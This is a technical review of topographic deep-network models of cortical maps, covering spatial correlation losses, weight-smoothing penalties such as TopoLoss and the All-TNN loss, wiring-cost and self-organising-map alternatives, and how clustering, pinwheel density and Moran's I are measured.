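The appendix to Keller, Gao and Welling's *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) gives the absolute loss they used in their version of the 2020 model. They summed it over all pairs in a layer of 4,096 units, about 8.4 million pairs. This is feasible, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. The first layer that Margalit and colleagues place on a sheet has 200,704 units and therefore about 20 billion pairs. Storing a four-byte correlation for each pair would take about 80 gigabytes, and the computer would have to recompute them all at every training step.

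Margalit and colleagues avoid this by comparing units only within a neighbourhood. They based its width on measurements of how far sideways connections reach in different areas of macaque cortex, scaled up to the human brain. The next table gives their layer sizes and neighbourhood widths. The remaining columns are rough calculations that assume square neighbourhoods and evenly spaced units.

| Layers | Matching brain area | Units per layer | Neighbourhood width | Pairs in the layer | Pairs in one neighbourhood | *D* at the average distance |
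|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Retina | 200,704 | 0.047 mm | 20 billion | 3,000 | 0.98 |
| 4 and 5 | V1 | 100,352 | 1.6 mm | 5 billion | 18,000 | 0.55 |
| 6 | V2 | 50,176 | 4 mm | 1.3 billion | 220,000 | 0.32 |
| 7 | V4 | 50,176 | 2.5 mm | 1.3 billion | 200,000 | 0.43 |
| 8 and 9 | Ventral temporal cortex | 25,088 | 31 mm | 315 million | 12 million | 0.06 |

V2 and V4 are visual areas between V1 and the ventral temporal cortex, the category-selective region on the underside of the brain. The neighbourhood width used for V1 does not match the biology. Margalit and colleagues note that the correct width would leave too few units in each neighbourhood to compare.

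Neighbourhoods also change which layouts the loss favours. If the loss covers every pair on the sheet, two separate face patches increase it, because they contain many similar units that lie far apart. If it covers only pairs within a neighbourhood, patches farther apart than the neighbourhood's width are never compared, so their separation does not increase the loss. Rathi and colleagues use small neighbourhoods partly for speed and partly so that the model satisfies local constraints instead of long-distance ones. They average the loss over five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer at each step, and found that the size and number of neighbourhoods had little effect on their results.

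### Why sheet size matters for the absolute loss

The last column of the table also gives the absolute loss's target correlation for two units at an average distance. The targets depend heavily on neighbourhood size. In layers 2 and 3, even two units in opposite corners of a neighbourhood are only 0.066 mm apart, which gives a target of 0.94. Every pair in the neighbourhood would have to correlate at 0.94 or more, so the units would be near-copies of each other. Margalit and colleagues call the correlations that the absolute loss requires in such layers "pathologically high".

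The targets are lower in the V1-like layers, but still too high for some pairs. Preferred edge angles repeat about every 3.5 mm across the model's map, so units that prefer perpendicular edges lie about 1.75 mm apart. The absolute loss gives these pairs a target correlation of 0.36, although they have little reason to correlate so strongly. In the late layers, most pairs are so far apart that their targets are close to zero.

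These targets also depend on measuring distance in millimetres. The target for two units 10 mm apart is 0.09, but it would be 0.5 if the distance were entered as 1 cm. Lee and colleagues could use the formula because it suited their sheet. On Keller and colleagues' 10 × 10 mm grid of 64 × 64 units, the target falls from 0.86 for immediate neighbours to 0.07 for opposite corners. The network's correlations came to roughly follow the curve that Lee and colleagues had measured in monkeys.

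The relative loss adjusts to sheet size because it depends only on how *D* varies from pair to pair. In a tiny neighbourhood *D* runs from 0.94 to 1, and Pearson's correlation rescales this narrow range like any other. The adjustment is incomplete because the shape of 1/(*d* + 1) still depends on the range of distances. Over very short distances it is almost a straight line, so all distances count about equally. Over 31 mm it drops steeply and then flattens, so the loss depends mostly on whether pairs of units within a few millimetres of each other are more alike than pairs farther apart.

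Margalit and colleagues trained five networks with each loss, starting from different random weights. Training was otherwise the same, and every network had a spatial weight of 0.25. The smoothness score in the comparison increases with how much more alike neighbouring units are than distant ones.

| Measure | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the map of edge angles, V1-like layer | 0.71 | 0.40 |
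| Pinwheel density, V1-like layer | 2.14 | 0.89 |
| Smoothness of the face map, late layer | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Average number of category-selective patches, late layer | 1.2 | 0.08 |

All five networks with the relative loss scored higher on the smoothness of edge-angle maps than all five with the absolute loss. The difference in pinwheels is less certain (*p* = 0.09). The networks with the relative loss were also slightly more accurate at recognising objects.

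The comparison in the table is less fair to the absolute loss than it appears. The researchers chose 0.25 because it gave the most brain-like maps with the relative loss, but the two losses are on different scales, so the same weight may not have the same strength in both. Keller and colleagues obtained face clusters with the absolute loss by using a weight about forty times as large. Their network had a different design and learned from labelled categories, so this factor is only a rough guide. With this weight, accuracy was about five points lower than without the loss (40.5% against 45.5%), close to the drop Margalit and colleagues found with the relative loss.

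However, the problem was probably not that the weight of 0.25 was too low. Responses in the late layer had an effective dimensionality, an estimate of the number of independent directions in which they vary, of 6.5 with the absolute loss and 13.2 with the relative one. The absolute loss had therefore already made the responses more uniform without producing an organised map, and a higher weight would probably have made them even more uniform, still without an organised map.

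The late maps depend on whether the network learns from labels, as well as on the spatial loss. Networks trained with the relative loss to name labelled categories scored only 0.09 for face-map smoothness at the same spatial weight, lower than the absolute-loss networks that learned without labels. Learning from labels made much less difference in the V1-like layer, where these networks scored 0.56 and had about as many pinwheels as the main model. The comparison of the two losses is therefore good evidence for the relative loss in early layers, where the absolute loss's targets are plainly unsuitable. For late layers, it shows only that the relative loss works better at one spatial weight and with one way of learning.

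### Placing units that share filters

Early TDANNs applied the spatial loss only to fully connected layers, where each unit has its own weights. Any layout of the units works in these layers because the units start out interchangeable. Lee and DiCarlo positioned the units randomly, while Keller and colleagues used a regular grid and found that the loss worked equally well.

Margalit and colleagues applied the loss to convolutional layers, where units in the same channel share a filter and so cannot change their responses independently. Suppose that in one part of the sheet a unit from channel P sits next to one from channel Q and far from one from channel R, while in another part P's unit sits next to R's and far from Q's. Making the neighbours in the first part more alike requires making filters P and Q more similar, which also makes P's and Q's units more similar in the second part, where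 they should differ. With 128 channels arranged differently at each of hundreds of places, most of these changes cancel out, and no map can form.

The researchers therefore look for a layout that can become smooth before they train the model. The procedure has six steps:

1. They train the network, an 18-layer convolutional design called ResNet-18, on the task loss alone.
2. They place each unit in the region of the sheet that corresponds to its receptive field, the part of the image that affects it.
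3. They improve the layout by swapping units, without losing this correspondence.
4. They freeze the positions for good.
5. They reset all the weights to random values.
6. They train the network again from the start, with the task loss and spatial loss together.

Step 3 swaps the positions of units based on their responses to gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes that vary in angle, width, position and colour. The computer picks a neighbourhood at random and calculates the correlations between the responses of all its units. It then swaps two randomly chosen units and undoes the swap if the spatial loss has gone up. It tries 500 swaps in each of 10,000 neighbourhoods. The researchers chose gratings because waves of activity with edge-like shapes cross the retina before an animal's eyes open and help to organise its visual system.

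Arranging the units by their responses gives the layout some order that remains after the weights are reset. If filter P's units usually sit near filter Q's, they still do after the reset, and training can make the two filters similar without creating conflicts elsewhere. The second round of training determines again which features P and Q detect.

The layout seems to account for part of the smoothness in the V1-like layer. Networks trained with a spatial weight of zero scored 0.28 to 0.39 on edge-angle map smoothness, while networks with random weights and random positions scored 0.03 to 0.04. This is probably because the swaps can bring together units from the same channel, which keep preferring the same angle whatever filter they learn. The spatial loss raises the score to between 0.64 and 0.83. In the late layer, networks without a spatial loss formed no clusters of category-selective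 units, so the layout alone cannot explain the face and place patches.

Margalit and colleagues consider shared filters biologically implausible, and they present the procedure as a way around them, not as a model of how a brain develops. The procedure requires training the network twice. The network in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* avoids the conflict by not sharing filters, but it needs far more weights. A layer the size of the V1-like one would have 100,352 separate sets of weights instead of 128.

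## Smoothing weights, and making maps without a penalty

A correlation loss compares units by their responses to a batch of inputs, so it has to be computed by running that batch through the network. In convolutional layers it also needs a layout worked out in advance. Another family of penalties avoids both requirements by comparing the units' incoming weights, which, together with the bias, determine how a unit responds to any input.

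### Blurring a sheet of weights

TopoLoss, the penalty introduced in *TopoNets*, compares a layer's weights with a blurred copy of themselves. At each training step the computer does the following:

1. It folds the weight matrix into a three-dimensional block. A fully connected layer with *d* inputs has one row of *d* weights per unit. The computer arranges the units on a grid of height *h* and width *w*, and each unit's weights extend along the depth, which gives a block of *h* × *w* × *d* numbers. A layer with 3,072 units and 768 inputs becomes 48 × 64 × 768. The sheet is as close to square as possible, because a square has the fewest units along its edges, where neighbours are missing.
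2. It blurs the block one slice at a time. A slice is an *h* × *w* map of the weights that all the units give to one input. The computer shrinks each slice by a factor of 3 in height and width and then enlarges it to its old size.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each slice and its blurred copy. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites.

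In a convolutional layer, each point on the sheet is a whole channel, and the depth of the block is the number of weights in that channel's filter. With 64 input channels and 128 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, the block measures 8 × 16 × 576.

The loss is the average similarity with a minus sign in front, so that smoother sheets score lower:

$$L_{\text{topo}} = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\cos(S_k, B_k), \qquad \cos(S, B) = \frac{\sum_u S_u B_u}{\sqrt{\sum_u S_u^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u B_u^2}}$$

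Here *S*<sub>k</sub> is one slice, *B*<sub>k</sub> is its blurred copy, *d* is the number of slices and *u* runs over the units on the sheet. Training minimises the task loss plus τ times *L*<sub>topo</sub>, where τ is the spatial weight. *TopoNets* tried values of τ from 0.5 to 50.

To illustrate what the loss rewards, suppose we shrink a strip of six weights by replacing each block of three with its average, then enlarge it by copying each average back to all three places.

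| Strip | Blurred copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | −0.33 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

Blurring leaves the first strip unchanged, so that strip has the lowest possible loss. In the alternating strip, blurring makes most of the weights cancel out. The dot product of the original and blurred weights is 2/3 and their lengths are 2.45 and 0.82, so their cosine similarity is 0.67 / (2.45 × 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

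The third strip has a patch as wide as those in the first, but it straddles two blocks and scores no better than the alternating strip. Plain averaging also doesn't make neighbouring blocks similar. Patches can grow wider than three units only if the enlarging step blends values from neighbouring blocks, as smoother kinds of image resizing do. The last strip shows that a completely uniform sheet is also optimal, so only the task loss keeps the units different.

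With plain averaging, the similarity equals the length of the blurred slice divided by the length of the original. Averaging nine random weights cuts their typical size to a third, so an untrained layer starts with a loss of about −0.33. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, so a network can't lower it just by shrinking its weights.

The blur was inspired by synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain grows too many connections and then removes many of them. The analogy is loose because blurring suppresses abrupt differences between neighbouring units but TopoLoss doesn't delete any weights.

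### Comparing each unit with its neighbours

The All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN), the model in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, compares adjacent units directly. Each unit has its own weights instead of a shared filter. The units for one image position form a small square on the sheet, and the squares are arranged in the same order as the positions in the image. For example, a layer with 16 channels and 10 × 10 positions becomes a sheet of 40 × 40 units, where each square is 4 × 4 units.

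The loss is the average cosine distance, meaning one minus the cosine similarity, between each unit's weights and those of the units below it and to its right:

$$L_{S} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\text{dist}(\mathbf{w}_{i,j},\mathbf{w}_{i+1,j}) + \text{dist}(\mathbf{w}_{i,j},\mathbf{w}_{i,j+1})}{2}$$

*l* runs over the layers, *N*<sub>l</sub> is the number of units in a layer, and *i* and *j* give a unit's row and column. Comparing each unit with the neighbours below it and to its right is enough, because distance is the same in both directions and the pairs with the units above and to the left are already counted. A control network that compared all eight neighbours performed about as well and had similar but smoother maps. The sheet wraps around, so the bottom row is next to the top row and the right edge is next to the left. Without wrapping, units at the edges would have fewer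 neighbours than those in the middle, which could produce differences between centre and edge unrelated to the images. With the loss switched off, the same network developed only salt-and-pepper maps.

A simpler formula penalises the squared difference between neighbouring weights:

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j\rVert^2,$$

where *E* is the set of neighbouring pairs. At each step, training pulls a unit's weights towards the average of its neighbours' weights. This loss depends on the size of the weights as well as their pattern. The weights (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of 0 but a squared difference of 25.

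Because the loss depends on the size of the weights, it can fall without any change in the map. In a network with ReLU units, halving a layer's incoming weights and biases and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but cuts the squared-difference loss to a quarter. Truong and Hasson use the Euclidean distance, the square root of the squared difference, which the same rescaling would halve. Their networks still formed maps, so the networks evidently didn't reduce the penalty through rescaling alone.

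### When similar weights give similar responses

Two units with identical weights and biases give identical responses to the same input. For weights that are merely similar, the answer depends on the inputs. Before the nonlinear function, the correlation between the responses of units *i* and *j* is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\Gamma\,\mathbf{w}_j}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\Gamma\,\mathbf{w}_i}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\Gamma\,\mathbf{w}_j}},$$

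where Γ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table of how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, this formula reduces to the cosine similarity of the weights. Otherwise the two numbers can differ greatly, as these invented pairs of units show:

| Weights of the two units | Inputs | Similarity of weights | Correlation of responses |
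|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | Uncorrelated, equally variable | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | Uncorrelated, the second varies ten times as widely | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Always equal to each other | 0 | 1 |

The third row illustrates why the All-TNN's designers chose to smooth weights. Units that detect different features can respond together because the features occur together in the training images, so correlated responses don't show that two units detect the same thing. The second row shows that smoothing weights doesn't necessarily produce correlated responses, but the designers checked that it did in their networks.

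Units with similar weights can respond differently for two other reasons. First, none of these losses includes the biases, so a unit with a very negative bias can output zero for most inputs after ReLU while its neighbour with the same weights is often active. Second, the units can receive different inputs. On the All-TNN's sheet, neighbours in different squares receive input from slightly different parts of the image, so if their weights are identical, they detect the same feature in two places.

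Truong and Hasson compared the two kinds of smoothing in the same networks. Their weight loss was the average Euclidean distance between adjacent units' weights, and their response loss was 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between adjacent units' responses. In small networks that recognised handwritten digits or small photographs, the weight loss produced slightly higher correlations between neighbours' responses than the response loss did, although it doesn't measure responses.

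The difference was larger in ResNet34, a deeper image network, which they fine-tuned with a sheet of 16 × 16 units near its output. Moran's *I*, a measure of clustering that is near 0 for a random layout and near 1 for a strongly clustered one, was 0.40 and 0.72 at the two strengths of the weight loss they tried, and between 0.2 and 0.3 with the response loss. The response loss made almost every unit correlate above 0.9 with others all over the sheet, so there were no separate patches.

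The likely reason is that 1 − *r* rewards similarity between neighbours but never penalises it between distant units. One strong signal shared by the whole sheet makes all neighbours correlate, and small differences on top of it can still carry the information the task needs. In support of this, Truong and Hasson found that when they rescaled each image's responses to the same overall strength, the responses varied in nearly as many independent directions as those of the non-topographic baseline.

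This result doesn't count directly against the relative loss of Margalit and colleagues, which also requires correlation to fall with distance. The two losses are also on different scales, so equal spatial weights don't make them equally strong. The findings on response smoothing changed between versions of the study. The earlier version, *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025), reported that response smoothing produced no smooth maps in the small networks, with strongly correlated units scattered among weakly correlated ones. In the later version, Moran's *I* was positive in the same kinds of network. Weight smoothing had the advantage in both versions.

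### What weight smoothing saves

The losses differ in how much computation they need and in how they handle convolutional layers:

| | Correlation loss | TopoLoss | All-TNN loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Responses to a batch | Weights with their blurred copy | Weights of adjacent units |
| Work per step depends on | Pairs of units and batch size | Number of weights | Number of weights |
| One point on a convolutional sheet | A unit that shares its filter | A whole channel | A unit with its own weights |
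| Layout from an already trained copy | Needed in convolutional layers | Not needed | Not needed |

Comparing every pair of units in one late-layer neighbourhood of Margalit and colleagues' model takes roughly 6 billion multiplications, for about 12 million pairs over 512 images. A language-model layer with 3,072 units and 768 inputs has only 2.4 million weights. The network uses each weight once for every token in the batch, but TopoLoss uses it only a few times per training step, regardless of batch size. This probably explains why the overhead was only 1–2% in preliminary tests in *TopoNets*.

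A weight loss also doesn't depend on which inputs are in a batch, so it lacks the sampling noise of the correlation loss. The training data still affect the map, because the task loss shapes the weights. Researchers still have to present pictures or sentences to the network to find out what the patches respond to.

TopoLoss needs no layout worked out in advance because it moves whole channels' filters towards each other, and a layer's channels start out interchangeable. Each channel has one place on the sheet, so its filter never has to resemble different neighbours in different places. But the resulting map is smaller and less brain-like. A layer with 128 channels has only 128 points on its sheet, and distance across the sheet is unrelated to distance in the image. Margalit and colleagues' sheet for such a layer has 100,352 units, arranged by image position as well as by feature. The All-TNN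 also arranges units by image position without a prepared layout, but to do so it has to give up shared filters and store far more weights.

### Maps from local connections

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, object that a correlation loss builds in the pattern that a model of the cortex should explain. Their Interactive Topographic Network has no term that compares units. It penalises long connections instead, with the formula

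$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{1 + w_{ij}^2},$$

where *D*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between two units and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of their connection. The fraction is about 0.01 for a weight of 0.1, 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 10. A connection therefore never costs more than its squared length, and the network can keep a few strong long connections if they help enough with the task.

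An ordinary image network, pretrained and frozen, feeds three further layers that represent successive parts of the inferior temporal cortex. Each layer has a 32 × 32 sheet of excitatory units and another of inhibitory units, with connections both within and between layers. Only excitatory units send signals to the next layer. Without this restriction, the wiring penalty produced almost no map. The penalty's effect resembles weight smoothing. If two neighbours get positive input mainly from the same nearby units in the layer below, their weights overlap, although the loss does not compare them.

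The trained model had patches of units that preferred faces, objects or scenes, and the correlation between two units' responses fell smoothly with the distance between them. Patches for the same category were also in roughly the same place in all three layers, because connections between matching places in adjacent layers are the shortest. A smoothness loss computed separately for each layer does not encourage this alignment.

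Blauch and colleagues then silenced 20% of the last layer's units around the point most selective for one of the three categories. The model became much worse at recognising that category and somewhat worse at the other two, so the patches were specialised but not independent modules.

The maps partly reflect the researchers' choices. For each version of the model, they chose the strength of the wiring penalty that gave the most organised map. They also added random noise to the connections because it helped maps form, although it wasn't strictly necessary. The frozen network below has no map, so the model does not explain how maps arise in early vision.

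In *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization* (2024), Qian, Dehghani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with no spatial penalty, only to name the objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They arranged each layer's channels on a sheet and replaced each channel's output with an average over its neighbours, a simple stand-in for sideways connections in the cortex. In some versions, nearby channels had more weight, or more distant ones had negative weight. At the edges of a sheet, the average included outputs from the previous layer, which linked neighbouring layers. The range of averaging shrank during training, so broad patches could form first and finer detail later.

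These networks developed smooth maps of edge angle in early layers and category-preferring patches in late ones, and averaging over a wider range changed the size of the patches. The researchers conclude that local sideways connections alone may be enough to organise the cortex. But averaging makes neighbours alike before any learning. If four channels in a row have unrelated, equally variable outputs, the average of the first three and the average of the last three share two of their three terms and correlate at 0.67. Averages centred two places apart correlate at 0.33. Some of the smoothness is therefore built in, while training determines what the patches respond to.

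Accuracy also fell, from 69.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 53% for the version with Gaussian weighting, in which nearby channels count more. Qian and colleagues emphasise that this beats the 43.9% of Margalit and colleagues' model, but that model learned without labels. Its spatial loss lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, while the averaging lowered it by about 17. Topoformer, a transformer language model, applies a similar local restriction inside its attention blocks.

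### Fitting a map to a finished network

A self-organising map, a method developed by Teuvo Kohonen, adds a sheet of new units to a network that has already finished training. Each new unit has a tuning vector **m**, a list of numbers that describes the pattern of network activity it stands for. For every input, the algorithm finds the unit whose tuning vector is closest to the network's activity **x**, called the winner, and moves it and its neighbours on the sheet towards **x**:

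$$\mathbf{m}_j \leftarrow \mathbf{m}_j + \eta\, g(d_{jc})\,(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}_j)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and *g* shrinks as the distance *d*<sub>jc</sub> between unit *j* and the winner *c* grows. For example, if three units in a row are tuned to 0, 5 and 10 and the input is 9, the third unit wins. If η is 0.5 and *g* is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its neighbour and 0 for the first unit, the tunings become 0, 6 and 9.5. Over many inputs, the units' tunings spread out to cover the kinds of activity that occur, while neighbours stay similar because they move together.

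Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted a 20 × 20 sheet to a late layer of AlexNet, using the layer's 4,096 activations for each of 50,000 photographs and leaving AlexNet's weights unchanged. The sheet developed large zones for animals and for inanimate objects, other zones for big and for small things, and compact patches for faces and scenes. Unrecognisable, distorted pictures that kept the originals' texture and rough shape produced nearly the same animal–object map (*r* = 0.93), so the zones seem to reflect visual features more than any abstract idea of an animal. Sheets fitted to an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels had no such zones. Even with the trained network, some known features of the human map didn't appear.

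Doshi and Konkle thus show that training on object recognition alone can produce features that fit on a smooth sheet with a face patch. A face patch in a network trained with a spatial loss is therefore only weak evidence that the loss has changed what the network can distinguish. Adding the sheet leaves the network's representations unchanged, so it can't bring benefits such as fewer independent directions in the responses. *TopoNets* makes this the main argument against the method. Blauch and colleagues add that a self-organising map arranges one set of features and doesn't explain how several successive areas come to have matching maps.

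Researchers still use the method to compare trained models. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* applied it to models of different senses, using the layers that best match the brain's primary sensory areas. The models of vision, touch and hearing all produced maps in which neighbouring units represented similar stimuli.

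## How clustering is measured

Researchers find the pattern on a trained sheet by presenting inputs and recording which units respond. This method comes from brain imaging, where researchers use a functional localizer, a short set of contrasting stimuli, to find each volunteer's face or language areas. To compare a network with other networks or with a brain, researchers reduce the resulting map to a number. These numbers are easy to misread because some rise when a map merely gets blurrier, and because papers use "smoothness" for at least three different quantities.

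### From responses to a coloured sheet

The read-out has six steps:

1. Choose two classes of stimuli that differ in the property of interest. To find face units, Margalit and colleagues compare 288 pictures of faces with 1,152 pictures of bodies, written characters, places and objects. To find language units, Rathi and colleagues compare 160 sentences with 160 strings of non-words, all twelve words long.
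2. Run all the stimuli through the network and record every unit's activations.
3. Compute each unit's selectivity for the first class.
4. Work out which selectivities are too large to be chance, allowing for the number of units tested.
5. Colour each point of the sheet by its unit's selectivity, for example red for one class and blue for the other.
6. Draw borders around groups of neighbouring units that pass a threshold.

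The usual measure of selectivity is the t-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{on}} - \bar{x}_{\text{off}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{on}}^2}{n_{\text{on}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{off}}^2}{n_{\text{off}}}}},$$

where *x̄* is the unit's average response to a class, *s*² is the variance of those responses and *n* is the number of stimuli. Suppose that a unit's average response is 5 to faces and 4 to other pictures, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. With 100 pictures in each class, *t* is 3.5. With 400 it is 7.1, although the unit has not changed. A high *t* is therefore strong evidence of a preference, which may still be a weak one. In the face comparison above, a unit reaches a *t* of 4 if its average responses differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A related measure, d′, divides the difference by the standard deviation alone and doesn't grow with the number of stimuli.

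The fourth step is necessary because a network has so many units. Rathi and colleagues test 18,816 units across 24 sheets, and at the usual 5% level about 940 would pass by chance. The standard correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th of *m* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. With ten units whose five smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.025. Three units pass, compared with five without the correction.

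Researchers also need a separate set of stimuli to describe what a patch does. Some units pass the threshold partly by chance, so on the stimuli used to choose them they look more selective than they really are. Rathi and colleagues therefore use one set of sentences to find the language units and another to measure their responses.

### Patch count and area

Rathi and colleagues build each cluster by starting from the most selective unit and repeatedly adding the cluster's most selective neighbour until no neighbour is significant. They repeat this elsewhere and discard clusters of fewer than ten units. Margalit and colleagues smooth the map, threshold it, and keep connected regions of between 1 cm² and 45 cm². On their late-layer sheet, which is 70 mm wide, the lower limit covers about 500 units and the upper limit covers more than nine tenths of the sheet.

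The number of patches depends on these settings. In a row of units with *t*-values 1, 6, 7, 3, 6, 8 and 1, a threshold of 5 gives two patches of two units, and a threshold of 2 gives one patch of five. Margalit and colleagues use separate settings for human cortex and for each type of model, because the maps differ in size and selectivity range. That is reasonable, but a match in patch count is then only as convincing as the choice of settings.

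Some measures of clustering don't require defining borders. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) measures the average distance between the 16 units that matter most for a class on a 16 × 24 sheet. Sixteen units chosen at random would be 10.6 grid steps apart on average, so a smaller average indicates clustering.

### Similarity against distance

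A map can also be smooth without having any patches. To measure smoothness, Margalit and colleagues group many pairs of units by distance and plot the average difference in tuning for each group. Tuning means a unit's preferred edge angle in the early layer and its category selectivity in the late one. They divide each average by the value expected by chance, so 1 means that units at that distance are no more alike than random pairs.

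The smoothness score comes from two points on this curve:

$$S = \frac{x_{\max} - x_0}{x_0},$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the difference between the nearest pairs and *x*<sub>max</sub> is the largest difference at any distance. For a curve of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 the score is (1.0 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. For a random layout the curve is flat and the score is close to 0. It can't be negative, because the maximum is never below the first point. A sheet whose neighbours were less alike than distant units could therefore also score 0.

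### Pinwheel density

To count pinwheels, Margalit and colleagues average the preferred angles of nearby units to make a fine grid of pixels. For each pixel, they go clockwise around its eight neighbours and add up the changes in preferred angle. If the neighbours prefer 0, 22.5, 45 and so on up to 157.5 degrees, the changes add up to 180 degrees, which covers every possible edge angle once, and the pixel is a pinwheel centre. If the angles rise along one side and fall back along the other, the sum is zero. They exclude pixels where the nearby units disagree too much. This matters because averaging random angles can also produce a smooth-looking map with pinwheels.

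The number of pinwheels per square millimetre depends on the scale of the map, so researchers multiply it by the square of the column spacing, the distance over which preferred angles repeat. Three pinwheels per mm² at a spacing of 1 mm give a density of 3. A quarter of a pinwheel per mm² at a spacing of 3.5 mm, as in the vision model, gives almost the same density. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* reanalysed recordings from tree shrews, ferrets, galagos and cats and found densities statistically indistinguishable from π, the value predicted by one theory of how the maps form. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports a somewhat lower density, 2.62, in the wallaby.

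### Moran's *I*

Moran's *I* comes from geography, and it applies to any map that has one number at each point:

$$I = \frac{N \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j}{W \sum_{i} z_i^2}, \qquad z_i = x_i - \bar{x}$$

Here *N* is the number of units, and *z*<sub>i</sub> is the value *x*<sub>i</sub> of unit *i*, often its *t*-statistic, minus the sheet's average *x̄*. The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if units *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. Neighbours on the same side of the average raise *I*, and neighbours on opposite sides lower it. Rathi and colleagues count all eight surrounding cells as neighbours.

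A 4 × 4 grid has 42 neighbouring pairs, including diagonals. If the left half has the value 1 and the right half −1, ten pairs cross the border and 32 do not, so *I* = (32 − 10)/42 = 0.52. On a checkerboard, the 24 horizontal and vertical pairs differ and the 18 diagonal pairs match, so *I* = (18 − 24)/42 = −0.14. If only cells that share an edge counted as neighbours, the checkerboard would score −1. A random layout scores −1/(*N* − 1) on average, which is −0.07 here and close to zero on a large sheet.

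Moran's *I* also rises with the number of points. A grid split into two halves with opposite values scores 0.52 at 4 × 4, 0.79 at 8 × 8 and 0.94 at 28 × 28, because a smaller share of neighbouring pairs crosses the border between the halves. The brain map that Rathi and colleagues use for comparison has 32,492 points and their model's sheet has 784, so the brain could score higher even if both had the same pattern.

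### Three meanings of "smoothness"

*TopoNets* cites Margalit and colleagues for its smoothness score but defines it differently, as the highest minus the lowest value on a plot of response correlation against distance. Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, also report "smoothness", and theirs is Moran's *I*. Consider the 4 × 4 sheet with two halves again, and suppose that units in the same half respond identically while the two halves respond in exactly opposite ways:

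| Definition | Score of the same sheet |
|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues: rise in tuning difference, divided by its value for the nearest pairs | 5 |
| *TopoNets*: highest minus lowest average correlation | 1.67 |
| Al-Tahan and colleagues: Moran's *I* | 0.52 |

A smoothness of 0.5 in one paper can be compared with a 0.5 in another only if both were computed using the same measure, stimuli and distance groups.

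### Blur that imitates a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. To make a model's map comparable, researchers blur it, replacing each unit's value with a weighted average of the values at and around it. Rathi and colleagues treat units as 1 mm apart and use a bell-shaped blur 2 mm wide at half its height, so a unit's nearest neighbours count half as much as the unit itself.

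Blurring makes any layout look clustered, for the same reason that averaging over neighbouring channels made them alike in the network of Qian and colleagues. If every unit on a large sheet has an unrelated random value, replacing each value with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it makes units side by side correlate at 0.67 and diagonal neighbours at 0.44, because their blocks overlap. Moran's *I* rises from 0 to about 0.56, though the layout is still random.

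The same calculation for the blur used by Rathi and colleagues gives 0.60. Their non-topographic baseline scored 0.11 before blurring and 0.60 after, so the blur alone can account for the baseline's apparent clustering.

Blurring every model in the same way makes the comparison fair, but it also compresses the scale, because random layouts start at 0.6 instead of 0. A wider blur compresses the scale more. Reporting the unblurred score as well, as Rathi and colleagues do, avoids this problem. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* uses a blur width of 4 mm for its clustering scores and 8 mm for the maps in several of its main figures, and attributes the small clusters in its non-topographic network mainly to the blur.

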